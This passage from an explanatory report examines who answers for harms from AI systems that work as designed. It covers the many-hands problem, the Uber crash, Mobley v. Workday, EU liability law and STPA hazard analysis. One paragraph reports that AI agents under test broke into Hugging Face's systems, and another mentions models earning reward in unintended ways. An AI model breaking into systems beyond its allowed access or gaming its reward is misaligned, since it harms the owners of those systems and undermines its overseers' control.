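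Clear interfaces help for a similar reason. If the parser and the ranker exchange a well-defined form, the parser's maker can improve how it reads dates without asking the ranker's maker to change anything. But in the research on ordinary software that Widder and Nafus review, some studies found that modular programs were less likely to need repair and easier to fix, while others found that too many small parts caused errors where the parts met. AI components are also harder to separate than ordinary ones. A developer can't take the base model out of a model that was trained further from it the way a car maker can replace a faulty brake pad. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that organisations along the chain keep few consistent records, so it is hard to find where a failure began or who could repair it.

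One response would be to let everyone see everything, but this would take a lot of work. Ten organisations form 45 pairs, each of which would need a way to share information. If each organisation updated its product once a month, each would have to consider 108 updates a year from the other nine, and someone would also have to check how the updates affected one another. Close collaboration is slow as well. Widder and Nafus describe a project to build a patient intake form for community health workers in North Carolina, in which the developers met the workers every week for 19 months and then every two weeks for another six. That may be worthwhile for one form, but a company with 10,000 customers could not do the same for each of them.

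It can also be illegal to give everyone involved full visibility into a system. A hospital generally can't publish its patients' records so that a distant clinic can check the labels. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors of hiring software may have no legal right to use applicants' data to develop their models, and may lack the reliable information about applicants' race or sex that they would need to test for discrimination. Vendors also protect their algorithms as trade secrets. Some of this secrecy is self-serving, but a law that abolished all of it would expose applicants' and patients' private data as well as vendors' trade secrets.

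Much of the useful information is less sensitive than that. The clinic with the dusty camera needs to know that the model was trained on clean images, but it does not need the images themselves or the model's inner workings. The trainer needs to know that the clinic's camera is dusty. Neither fact is secret, but neither organisation has much reason to mention it until the model starts missing cases.

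## Who answers for the harm

Suppose dust on a clinic's camera hides the first signs of eye disease, the screening software misses them, and a patient loses her sight. The data collector, the model's trainer, the integrator and the clinic each did their job competently, but each had only part of the information needed to prevent the injury. The patient may want an explanation, money, or a change that protects the next patient, and different people may owe her each of these.

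### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described what he called the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole institution. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether that person could have acted differently.

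In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson explains how to apply these two tests. The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the person's act. It fails when several people each did enough to cause the harm. Suppose a company can release a product if either of two managers approves it, and both do. Neither approval was necessary, so on the usual test neither manager caused the release. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else done enough to cause the harm. On this test, both managers caused the release. This also rules out the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which everyone involved could otherwise use.

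The second test allows two excuses, ignorance and compulsion, but Thompson limits both. Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. Nor does it excuse executives who did not foresee a particular mistake but should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The trainer of the eye-disease model had never heard of this clinic's camera, but could have been expected to know that many clinics take worse photographs than a research hospital does. Officials who plead compulsion usually mean that they disliked their options, and they still answer for the one they chose.

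More people are responsible under these tests than the phrase "many hands" suggests. But Thompson concedes that the harm can be far larger than all the individual faults combined. A trainer who discards blurred images makes a small error of judgement, even if a thousand people go blind as a result, and a punishment that fits the error would be too light for the harm.

Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing in 1996 and added three more barriers to accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) restates. Developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs. People blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. Companies own software and profit from it while refusing liability for what it does. A developer whose system works as intended can't blame a bug, but can point to the tests it passed. UnitedHealth made this kind of defense in its reply to New York's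 regulators, saying that its algorithm predicted costs very well.

### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to find those responsible. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when the machine involved can learn, there may be nobody responsible to find. His argument is that we hold manufacturers and operators responsible for a machine because they can predict what it will do. A machine that learns can behave in ways they are in principle unable to predict, so they cannot fairly be blamed or made to pay for that behaviour. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, which leaves a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion, and the book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates their view with a self-driving car that hits someone.

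This argument is weak because a trainer can predict harm without knowing whom it will affect. If a model gets 1% of test cases wrong, its trainer can predict that it will misdiagnose about one in a hundred patients, though not which ones. Drug companies can predict side effects in the same way, and they are still considered to bear some responsibility for them. By Thompson's standard, knowing the kind of error is enough to make the trainer responsible.

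Most of the harms in earlier sections don't involve the kind of gap Matthias describes. Robodebt applied a fixed rule that government lawyers had warned about. The makers of the hospital algorithm chose to predict costs, and anyone could have asked whether costs reflect illness equally well in every group. Matthias's argument is stronger when a model earns its reward in a way its developers never imagined. Even then, the developers chose to release a model whose behaviour they could not predict, and they may be to blame if they took too few precautions. If they took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody is to blame. That can happen without AI, as when an earthquake stronger than any on record destroys a well-built bridge.

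By 2023 Matthias himself was stressing the role of power, telling The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". That problem would be a failure to enforce responsibility rather than a lack of anyone to hold responsible.

### Whether an organisation can be responsible

If no individual's fault matches the harm, the organisation itself may be responsible. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is, which he called the problem of no hands. In a hypothetical example of how this might happen, a hospital committee can buy a model only if it is accurate and staff can check its advice.

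| Member | Is it accurate? | Can staff check it? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each condition separately, both pass and the hospital buys the model, even though two of the three members oppose the purchase. When the model injures a patient, the nurse and the manager can say they opposed buying it, and the doctor can say she believed it was safe.

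Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think conclusions like Pettit's are hasty. In the invented case, the nurse and the manager could have objected to a voting procedure that was about to approve something they thought unsafe, and the doctor may have formed her belief carelessly. Looking more closely at what each member could have done narrows the gap in responsibility, though it may not always remove it.

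The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a long dispute over how to hold groups responsible without being unfair to members who did not directly cause the harm. Thompson thinks we can fine or condemn an organisation without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. But he objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because that treats an executive who ignored a warning and a clerk who never saw it as equally guilty or equally innocent.

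Pettit's argument also doesn't cover a whole supply chain. A hospital committee has a procedure for making decisions together, but the companies that supply a model's data, training and software usually have contracts only with the companies next to them in the chain, so they don't make decisions as a group. Each company might be responsible as an organisation, but the problem of many hands would then arise among companies instead of people.

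### Blame for the past and duties for the future

Much of the difficulty comes from using the question "who is responsible?" to ask both who deserves blame for a past harm and who has a duty to prevent the next one. A company or a legislature can assign that duty in advance, whether or not anyone did wrong before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate. Someone may have to explain a decision without having to pay for it, and Nissenbaum's work concentrates on this duty to explain.

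Thompson proposes that an organisation name particular people in advance to watch over its structure and change it when it creates risks. If they fail to do so, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the disaster. These overseers need to be independent, so that nobody can put pressure on them, and well informed, so that they cannot plead ignorance. The two conditions can conflict, because overseers often learn most from colleagues they have known for years. Thompson notes the irony that his solution to the problem of many hands involves even more people.

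Thompson does not think that duties for the future can replace blame for the past. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have split the commission. Thompson accepts that this choice was politically understandable, but argues that a report that neglects individual responsibility gives later decision-makers poor guidance.

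### The nearest human

People can also be too quick to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system despite having only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator likewise protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame. The operator is easy to blame because they were there and their mistake is simple to describe.

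On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported its findings in November 2019.

The investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. No component had broken, but the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it held back from braking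 for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake sharply. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving.

Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone and spent about a third of the journey looking down. People who supervise a machine but rarely have to intervene tend to stop paying attention, an effect known as automation complacency. Uber had made this more likely by cutting the operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and it seldom checked the video recordings of them.

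The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The others were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Vasquez was the only one of these parties to face criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

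Vasquez was partly to blame, because her job was to watch the road. She meets Thompson's tests for responsibility, since she helped cause the death and could have acted otherwise. The people who delayed the car's braking and removed the second operator also meet those tests, and they should have known that a lone supervisor might look away. Elish's metaphor describes the prosecutions better than the investigation, because the investigators took the company's decisions seriously.

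A similar dispute arose in 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI companies described the agents as "rogue" or "misaligned", which emphasises the models' unintended behaviour. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) responds that OpenAI's decision-makers set the agents' goals and safeguards, and that investigators should start with those decisions.

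### Suing the vendor

American courts have so far had to fit AI vendors into categories that Congress wrote for other businesses. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to collect, process and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. According to his complaint, Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics, the company whose models screened applicants for 156 employers.

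Mobley's main claims rely on disparate impact, a legal rule under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a group, regardless of intent. The rule suits systems that work as intended, since the plaintiff doesn't have to prove malice or a malfunction. But the federal laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday replied that it is neither. In January 2024 the court dismissed the case because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, but it let him try again, according to Law and the Workplace (2024).

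The plaintiff then argued that Workday acts as the employers' agent, and this time the court let the federal claims proceed. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin noted that the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. If employers hand over a traditional task, such as rejecting applicants, to an agent, the agent can be liable too, whether a person or a program does the work.

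Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who use the tool don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that if the vendor could not be sued either, it appeared that nobody would be liable. Dividing knowledge in this way creates a responsibility gap, which Lin closed by reading the word "agent" broadly.

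She also limited liability as an agent to vendors whose software does more than apply the employer's own criteria. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and rejects the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because it took no part in the decision.

In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had objected that hundreds of millions of people might sue, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Lin replied in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. In June 2026 she ruled that applicants could also sue under California law, because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its headquarters there. She also let a claim proceed that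 the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

The plaintiffs have since asked to bring class actions covering race, sex and disability as well as age. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the group suing over age, which more than 15,000 people had joined. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that each customer chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them. It also says that for most of the people who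 joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That is a good reason not to blame the software for every rejection. But it doesn't show that the software made no difference, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded at employers with the features on and at similar employers with them off. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age.

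The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. It has not yet decided whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent or whether its software discriminated against anyone.

### Making the employer answer

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, takes the opposite approach from Mobley. It puts every duty on the employer or employment agency that uses an automated hiring tool and none on the vendor, although the vendor usually has more of the information that an auditor needs. The employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

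Wright and colleagues measured compliance in a 2024 study called *Null Compliance*. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants, each from fewer than 5% of the employers. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An employer with no published audit may therefore be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have concluded that its recruiters keep enough discretion. The study got its title because an outsider cannot tell which.

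New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. An employer that breaks the law repeatedly faces penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the department relied largely on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them have little reason to complain.

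From 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Employers covered by the law can then no longer blame the computer, in Nissenbaum's sense, but they may still need the vendor's help to find out why the system made a recommendation.

Colorado tried to divide duties between the developers of AI systems and those who deploy them. Its AI Act of 2024 required both to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by systems that make important decisions about people. Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies more on telling people about automated decisions and giving them a way to challenge the results.

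### Provider and deployer in the European Union

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers before any harm occurs. A provider, usually the integrator, develops an AI system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, usually the operator, uses the system under its own authority. The main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software for screening job applicants.

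| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess and reduce risks, check the quality of the data, document the system, write instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people to oversee it |
| During use | Monitor how it performs, correct faults, and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, watch for risks, keep the logs, and warn the provider of problems |
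| Data | Training and test data that suit the intended purpose and setting | Suitable input data, where the deployer controls them |
| People affected | Give the deployer enough information to understand the results | Tell people about the system and, for many important decisions, explain its role if they ask |

The Act would require both companies to help prevent the injury at the eye clinic, and neither could assume that the other had dealt with the dust. The provider would have to test the product on images that reflect its intended setting, and say in the instructions how clean the images must be. The clinic would have to follow those instructions and, because it controls the photographs, make sure that they were good enough.

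A company can become a provider without building anything new if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may therefore take on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then supply the information and technical access that the new one needs, unless it had clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can thus avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use, and the new provider could then have duties that it lacks the knowledge to carry out.

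Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system, such as a résumé parser, must agree in writing with the provider on what information and help they will give. This legal requirement addresses the problem that each company sees only its own part, but suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

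The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not give injured people a right to compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive does, for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

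A court could therefore find the screening software defective even though it met its specification and every engineer had worked carefully. The patient would receive compensation without the court having to decide who was morally to blame. Matthias's gap matters less in practice as a result, because the maker's inability to predict the error is generally no defence. The main exception is for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries may remove even that defence in some circumstances.

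The directive also lets an injured person claim the full amount from any of the companies liable for the same damage. Suppose a court awards the patient €100,000, and the trainer and the integrator are both liable. She can collect it all from the integrator, which must then try to recover the trainer's share. If the trainer has gone bankrupt, the integrator bears the loss. A company that supplied a component can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the product it was built into. The trainer would therefore probably argue that the integrator should have made the software reject dusty images.

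Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, courts can also presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Without these rules, the patient would have to explain the inner workings of a model that even the clinic could not inspect.

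The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A job applicant rejected because of a biased ranking system could not claim under it, nor could someone who had repaid a false debt like those of Robodebt. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A rejected applicant in the EU therefore still relies mainly on national discrimination law and usually has to sue the employer.

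## How engineers search for hazards in a system that works

Engineers prefer to find a hazard before it injures someone. Many of their older methods begin with a list of parts that might break, which is little help when the harm comes from parts that work as intended.

### Starting from broken parts

Engineers introduced failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for weapons systems in 1949, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still lists it among the basic tools of safety engineering. Analysts go through a system's components and ask how each could fail to do its job, why, and with what effect. A common extension adds the severity and probability of each failure. Thomas's *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013) gives a sample worksheet, shortened here.

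| Component | Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | Leaks | Corrosion | Lost water | Catastrophic | 0.0001 |
| Valve | Sticks closed | Dirt, corrosion | No water | Catastrophic | 0.00012 |
| Valve | Sticks open | Corrosion, power | False trip | Marginal | 0.0002 |

The worksheet works well for finding a single part whose failure could cause an accident. But Thomas points out that analysts using it spend as much effort on harmless failures as on dangerous ones, consider only one failure at a time, and leave out every accident in which nothing fails.

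The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an example from car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries carried the cars with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and the ferries were stuck until tow trucks removed the cars. An FMEA of the device would probably have had rows for missing a theft and for cutting out on the motorway, but it would have had none for correctly detecting that a parked car was moving.

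Analysts can extend the method to a model's ordinary errors, for instance by listing "misses a sick patient" as a failure. That would not have helped with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, because nobody would list "predicts costs accurately" as a failure.

In HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, analysts look for ways a plant could depart from its design by combining words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. They find some possible accidents that involve no broken part, but they are less likely to discover that the design itself is wrong. They also need a fairly detailed design to work from, and by the time one exists, the remaining remedies are often small additions.

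In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson based on her view of safety as a control problem, analysts start with the harms they want to prevent and work back to the decisions that could cause them. They can begin before anyone has designed the system's parts.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

Suppose an agency pays a weekly benefit. A model scores each claim for the likelihood that the claimant is no longer entitled to the benefit, and flags claims that score above a threshold. A caseworker confirms or clears each flag, and the payment system stops payment on the confirmed ones.

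Analysts first ask everyone with a stake in the system what they could not accept losing. Two losses are enough for this example:

- L1: Someone entitled to the benefit cannot pay for food, rent or medicine.
- L2: The agency loses public money to people who are not entitled to it.

Without L2, the agency could make the system perfectly safe by never stopping a payment.

A hazard is a state that the designers can do something about. The agency can't control whether a claimant has savings, but it can control whether her money arrives. The hazards are therefore:

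- H1: An entitled claimant goes without payment (L1).
- H2: The agency keeps paying someone who is not entitled (L2).

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about ten hazards and advise against using the word "unsafe" to describe them. "The agency makes an unsafe decision," for example, would not specify what makes a decision unsafe.

Analysts can turn a hazard into a constraint by stating what must happen instead, such as "the agency must pay every entitled claimant on time". They can add a second constraint for when the first is violated, such as "if the agency wrongly stops a payment, it must discover this and pay before the claimant's rent is due".

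### Who controls what

Engineers next draw a diagram of the control structure, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. A table can show the same information.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the model's threshold and the caseworkers' targets | Cases closed, money saved |
| Model | Flags a claim for review | Caseworkers' past decisions |
| Caseworker | Stops or restarts a payment | The score, the earnings record, any reply from the claimant |
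| Payment system | Pays or withholds money | The bank's confirmation |

An analyst could also treat a flag as information instead of a command. Leveson and Thomas think confusing the two rarely matters, because analysts look for missing and misleading information later anyway.

The managers in this example have the power to act, but they see only cases closed and money saved. Both figures would still look good if half the people whose payments stopped were entitled to them. Successful appeals would reveal the problem, but the table shows no way for the results to reach the managers or the model's developers. The analysts have found this flaw before asking how any particular command might go wrong.

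### Four questions about every command

For each command, analysts ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller:

1. does not give it;
2. gives it;
3. gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
4. stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

An answer that leads to a hazard is an unsafe control action.

| Question | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | U1: The caseworker does not stop payment when the claimant has taken a full-time job | H2 |
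| Given | U2: The caseworker stops payment when the claimant is still entitled | H1 |
| Too early | U3: The caseworker stops payment before an entitled claimant has had time to answer | H1 |
| Too long | U4: The caseworker keeps payment stopped after the claimant has proved her entitlement | H1 |
| Given | U5: The managers lower the threshold when caseworkers have no time for more flags | H1 |

Each entry includes the circumstances that make the command unsafe, because stopping a payment is not unsafe in itself. These must be the actual circumstances rather than what the caseworker believes them to be. "When the caseworker wrongly believes the claimant has a job" is a possible cause of U2, so it belongs in the next step.

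STPA is a worst-case method, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work. An agency using STPA would therefore list a wrong flag from the model even if a caseworker checks every flag. This caution suits human review of AI, since doctors made little change to the hospital algorithm's choice of patients.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as "provably complete", but that applies only to the ways a command can be unsafe. An analyst still has to think of the circumstances, such as the full-time job or the slow reply.

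### Scenarios in which every part obeys

Analysts then ask why a controller would take each unsafe action, and why a safe command might not have its intended effect. Some answers involve broken parts, such as a crashed server, but the following three do not.

One scenario leads to U2. A claimant receives £1,800 in backdated holiday pay, which does not count under the benefit rules. Her employer correctly reports her total earnings. In the training data, a jump in earnings usually meant a new job, so the model gives her claim a score of 0.93, above the threshold of 0.9, and flags it. The agency writes to her, but she is in hospital. The caseworker's screen shows how much she earned but not what it was for. Under the agency's procedure, caseworkers must stop payment if earnings are over the limit and the claimant has not replied within 14 days, so the caseworker stops it.

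Another begins with U5. The managers lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, which they are entitled to do, and flags rise from 400 to 1,200 a day. The twenty caseworkers, who each work seven hours a day, now have seven minutes for each flag instead of 21. A phone call to a claimant takes 15 minutes, so the caseworkers decide from the file alone, which the procedure allows. The agency stops more payments and reports higher savings. Its developers then retrain the model on the caseworkers' decisions, and the model learns to predict which flags hurried caseworkers will confirm.

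In the last scenario, the caseworker correctly restarts a payment on Thursday afternoon. But the payment system prepared Friday's payments that morning, as it does every week, so the claimant waits another eight days.

### From scenarios to requirements

Analysts turn each unsafe action and its scenarios into requirements that someone can build and test.

| Requirement | Prevents | Who must act |
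|---|---|---|
| A report of a new full-time job must reach a caseworker within a week, whatever the model's score | U1 | The integrator |
| Before stopping a payment, a caseworker must speak to the claimant or ask the employer what the earnings were for | U2, U3 | The agency |
| The system must not send 20 caseworkers more than 420 flags a day, which gives them 20 minutes for each | U5 | The managers and the integrator |
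| Developers must not train the model on a decision until an independent reviewer has checked it | Learning from hurried decisions | The trainer |
| The payment system must send any overdue money on the day a caseworker restarts a payment | The eight-day wait | The integrator |
| A stop must end after 14 days unless a caseworker renews it with a reason | U4 | The integrator |

None of these requirements sets a target for the model's accuracy. A more accurate model would flag fewer entitled people, but those it still flagged would need the same protection.

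The requirements can also conflict. Speaking to every claimant protects entitled people, but it lets the agency keep paying people who are not entitled. Analysts can trace both effects back to the losses they identified at the start, but they cannot use STPA to decide which loss matters more.

### The objection that STPA gives no probabilities

The managers may reasonably want numbers before they decide. Suppose one flag in six is correct, as in the earlier fraud detector example. Of 420 flags a day, 70 then concern people who are no longer entitled. If speaking to claimants delays stopping each benefit by two weeks, and the benefit is £100 a week, the requirement costs £14,000 a day and protects up to 350 entitled people. STPA does not produce either figure. *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, says that STPA does not give users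 precise guidance on assessing or quantifying risk, and treats it as a complement to the rest of an organisation's safety management.

Thomas replies that a probability means little when the danger comes from a bad requirement. Engineers who know that a requirement is wrong should correct it, and those who give it a 5% chance of being wrong are only admitting that they have not finished checking it. Precise figures can also be badly wrong. The maker of the Boeing 787's batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

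This reply is good about requirements but weaker about learned models, because their errors recur at rates that developers can measure. The agency can use both approaches. It can use STPA to find the holiday-pay scenario, then count how many claimants receive backdated pay each month.

### The car industry's standard

Carmakers faced the same problem when cars began to steer and brake for themselves. Their main functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. It was not written for a camera that works but cannot make out what is in front of it. Dobbe recounts that after the fatal Florida crash of 2016, Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky".

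ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise because a specification is incomplete or a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the conditions. It also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. The 2022 edition replaced a preliminary version from 2019. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, illustrated here with invented examples.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
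|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops behind another car in daylight | Low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers know it |
| Unknown | The car would cope with a fallen kite, though nobody has considered one | The car would misread a mirrored lorry, and nobody has considered one |

Engineers can address a known hazardous scenario by improving the design, for example by adding radar, or by restricting the feature so that it switches off in low sun. They then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To find unknown hazardous scenarios, they drive in varied conditions, simulate unusual combinations of events and use analytical methods, including STPA. Each discovery moves a scenario from unknown to known, and a successful remedy moves it from hazardous to safe. A growing list of known hazards may therefore be a sign of progress.

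Engineers can't count the scenarios that remain unknown, but they can use test driving to estimate an upper limit on how often those scenarios lead to dangerous events. If cars drive n kilometres without a dangerous event, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per kilometre. To show that there is less than one such event per 10 million kilometres, they would need about 30 million kilometres without one. The result applies only to similar roads and weather, and a change to the software may invalidate it.

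The National Academies describe a similar limit on novelty detectors, which are supposed to raise an alarm when a model receives unfamiliar input. Developers can test a detector only on kinds of novelty they already know about, and they cannot check before release whether future novelties will resemble those. The National Academies recommend a catalogue of scenarios with a separate accuracy target for each, so that good results in common situations can't hide bad results in rare ones.

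ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the data used to train and test them, and the evidence that they are safe enough. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and treats as more provisional.

Engineers who sort scenarios for one vehicle at a time can still miss a hazard that arises from the fleet as a whole, such as the backlog of Waymos waiting for help during San Francisco's power cut.

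### Whether STPA finds more

Leveson and Thomas, the main developers of STPA, say that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. Leveson acknowledges that scientific comparisons with HAZOP are very rare.

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal, Arif, Arooj and Thomas the most scientific comparison. It examined a fertiliser plant's system for removing carbon dioxide. A HAZOP team analysed the system before the plant opened and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the design did not cut off a gas supply valve when another unit shut down. The HAZOP team had missed this flaw. An STPA team with less than half the people and time, and no knowledge of the fire, identified its causes and the necessary corrections. Each team included experts with more than a decade's experience of its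 method.

This is good evidence that STPA can find a real flaw that a competent HAZOP missed. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better overall, because the researchers compared the methods partly on an incident that HAZOP was already known to have missed. A fairer study would choose plants without knowing their history and count the flaws each method missed.

Aviation regulators have also tried the method. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe a project in which specialists from the American, European and Brazilian regulators, ICAO and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems. Without knowing which flaws had come to light in service, they found real flaws that independent teams using standard methods had missed. Most believed STPA would have caught the problems with Boeing's 737 MAX more reliably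 than current practice. The project's findings are the participants' own judgements, and Thomas helped develop STPA. According to a summary from MIT, staff at the US nuclear regulator reached similar conclusions in a 2021 trial, and Thomas also co-wrote the report on that trial.

There is less evidence about machine learning. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about using FMEA and STPA to assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They concluded that both methods could usefully structure this work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The study recorded first reactions and did not test how many hazards either method would find.

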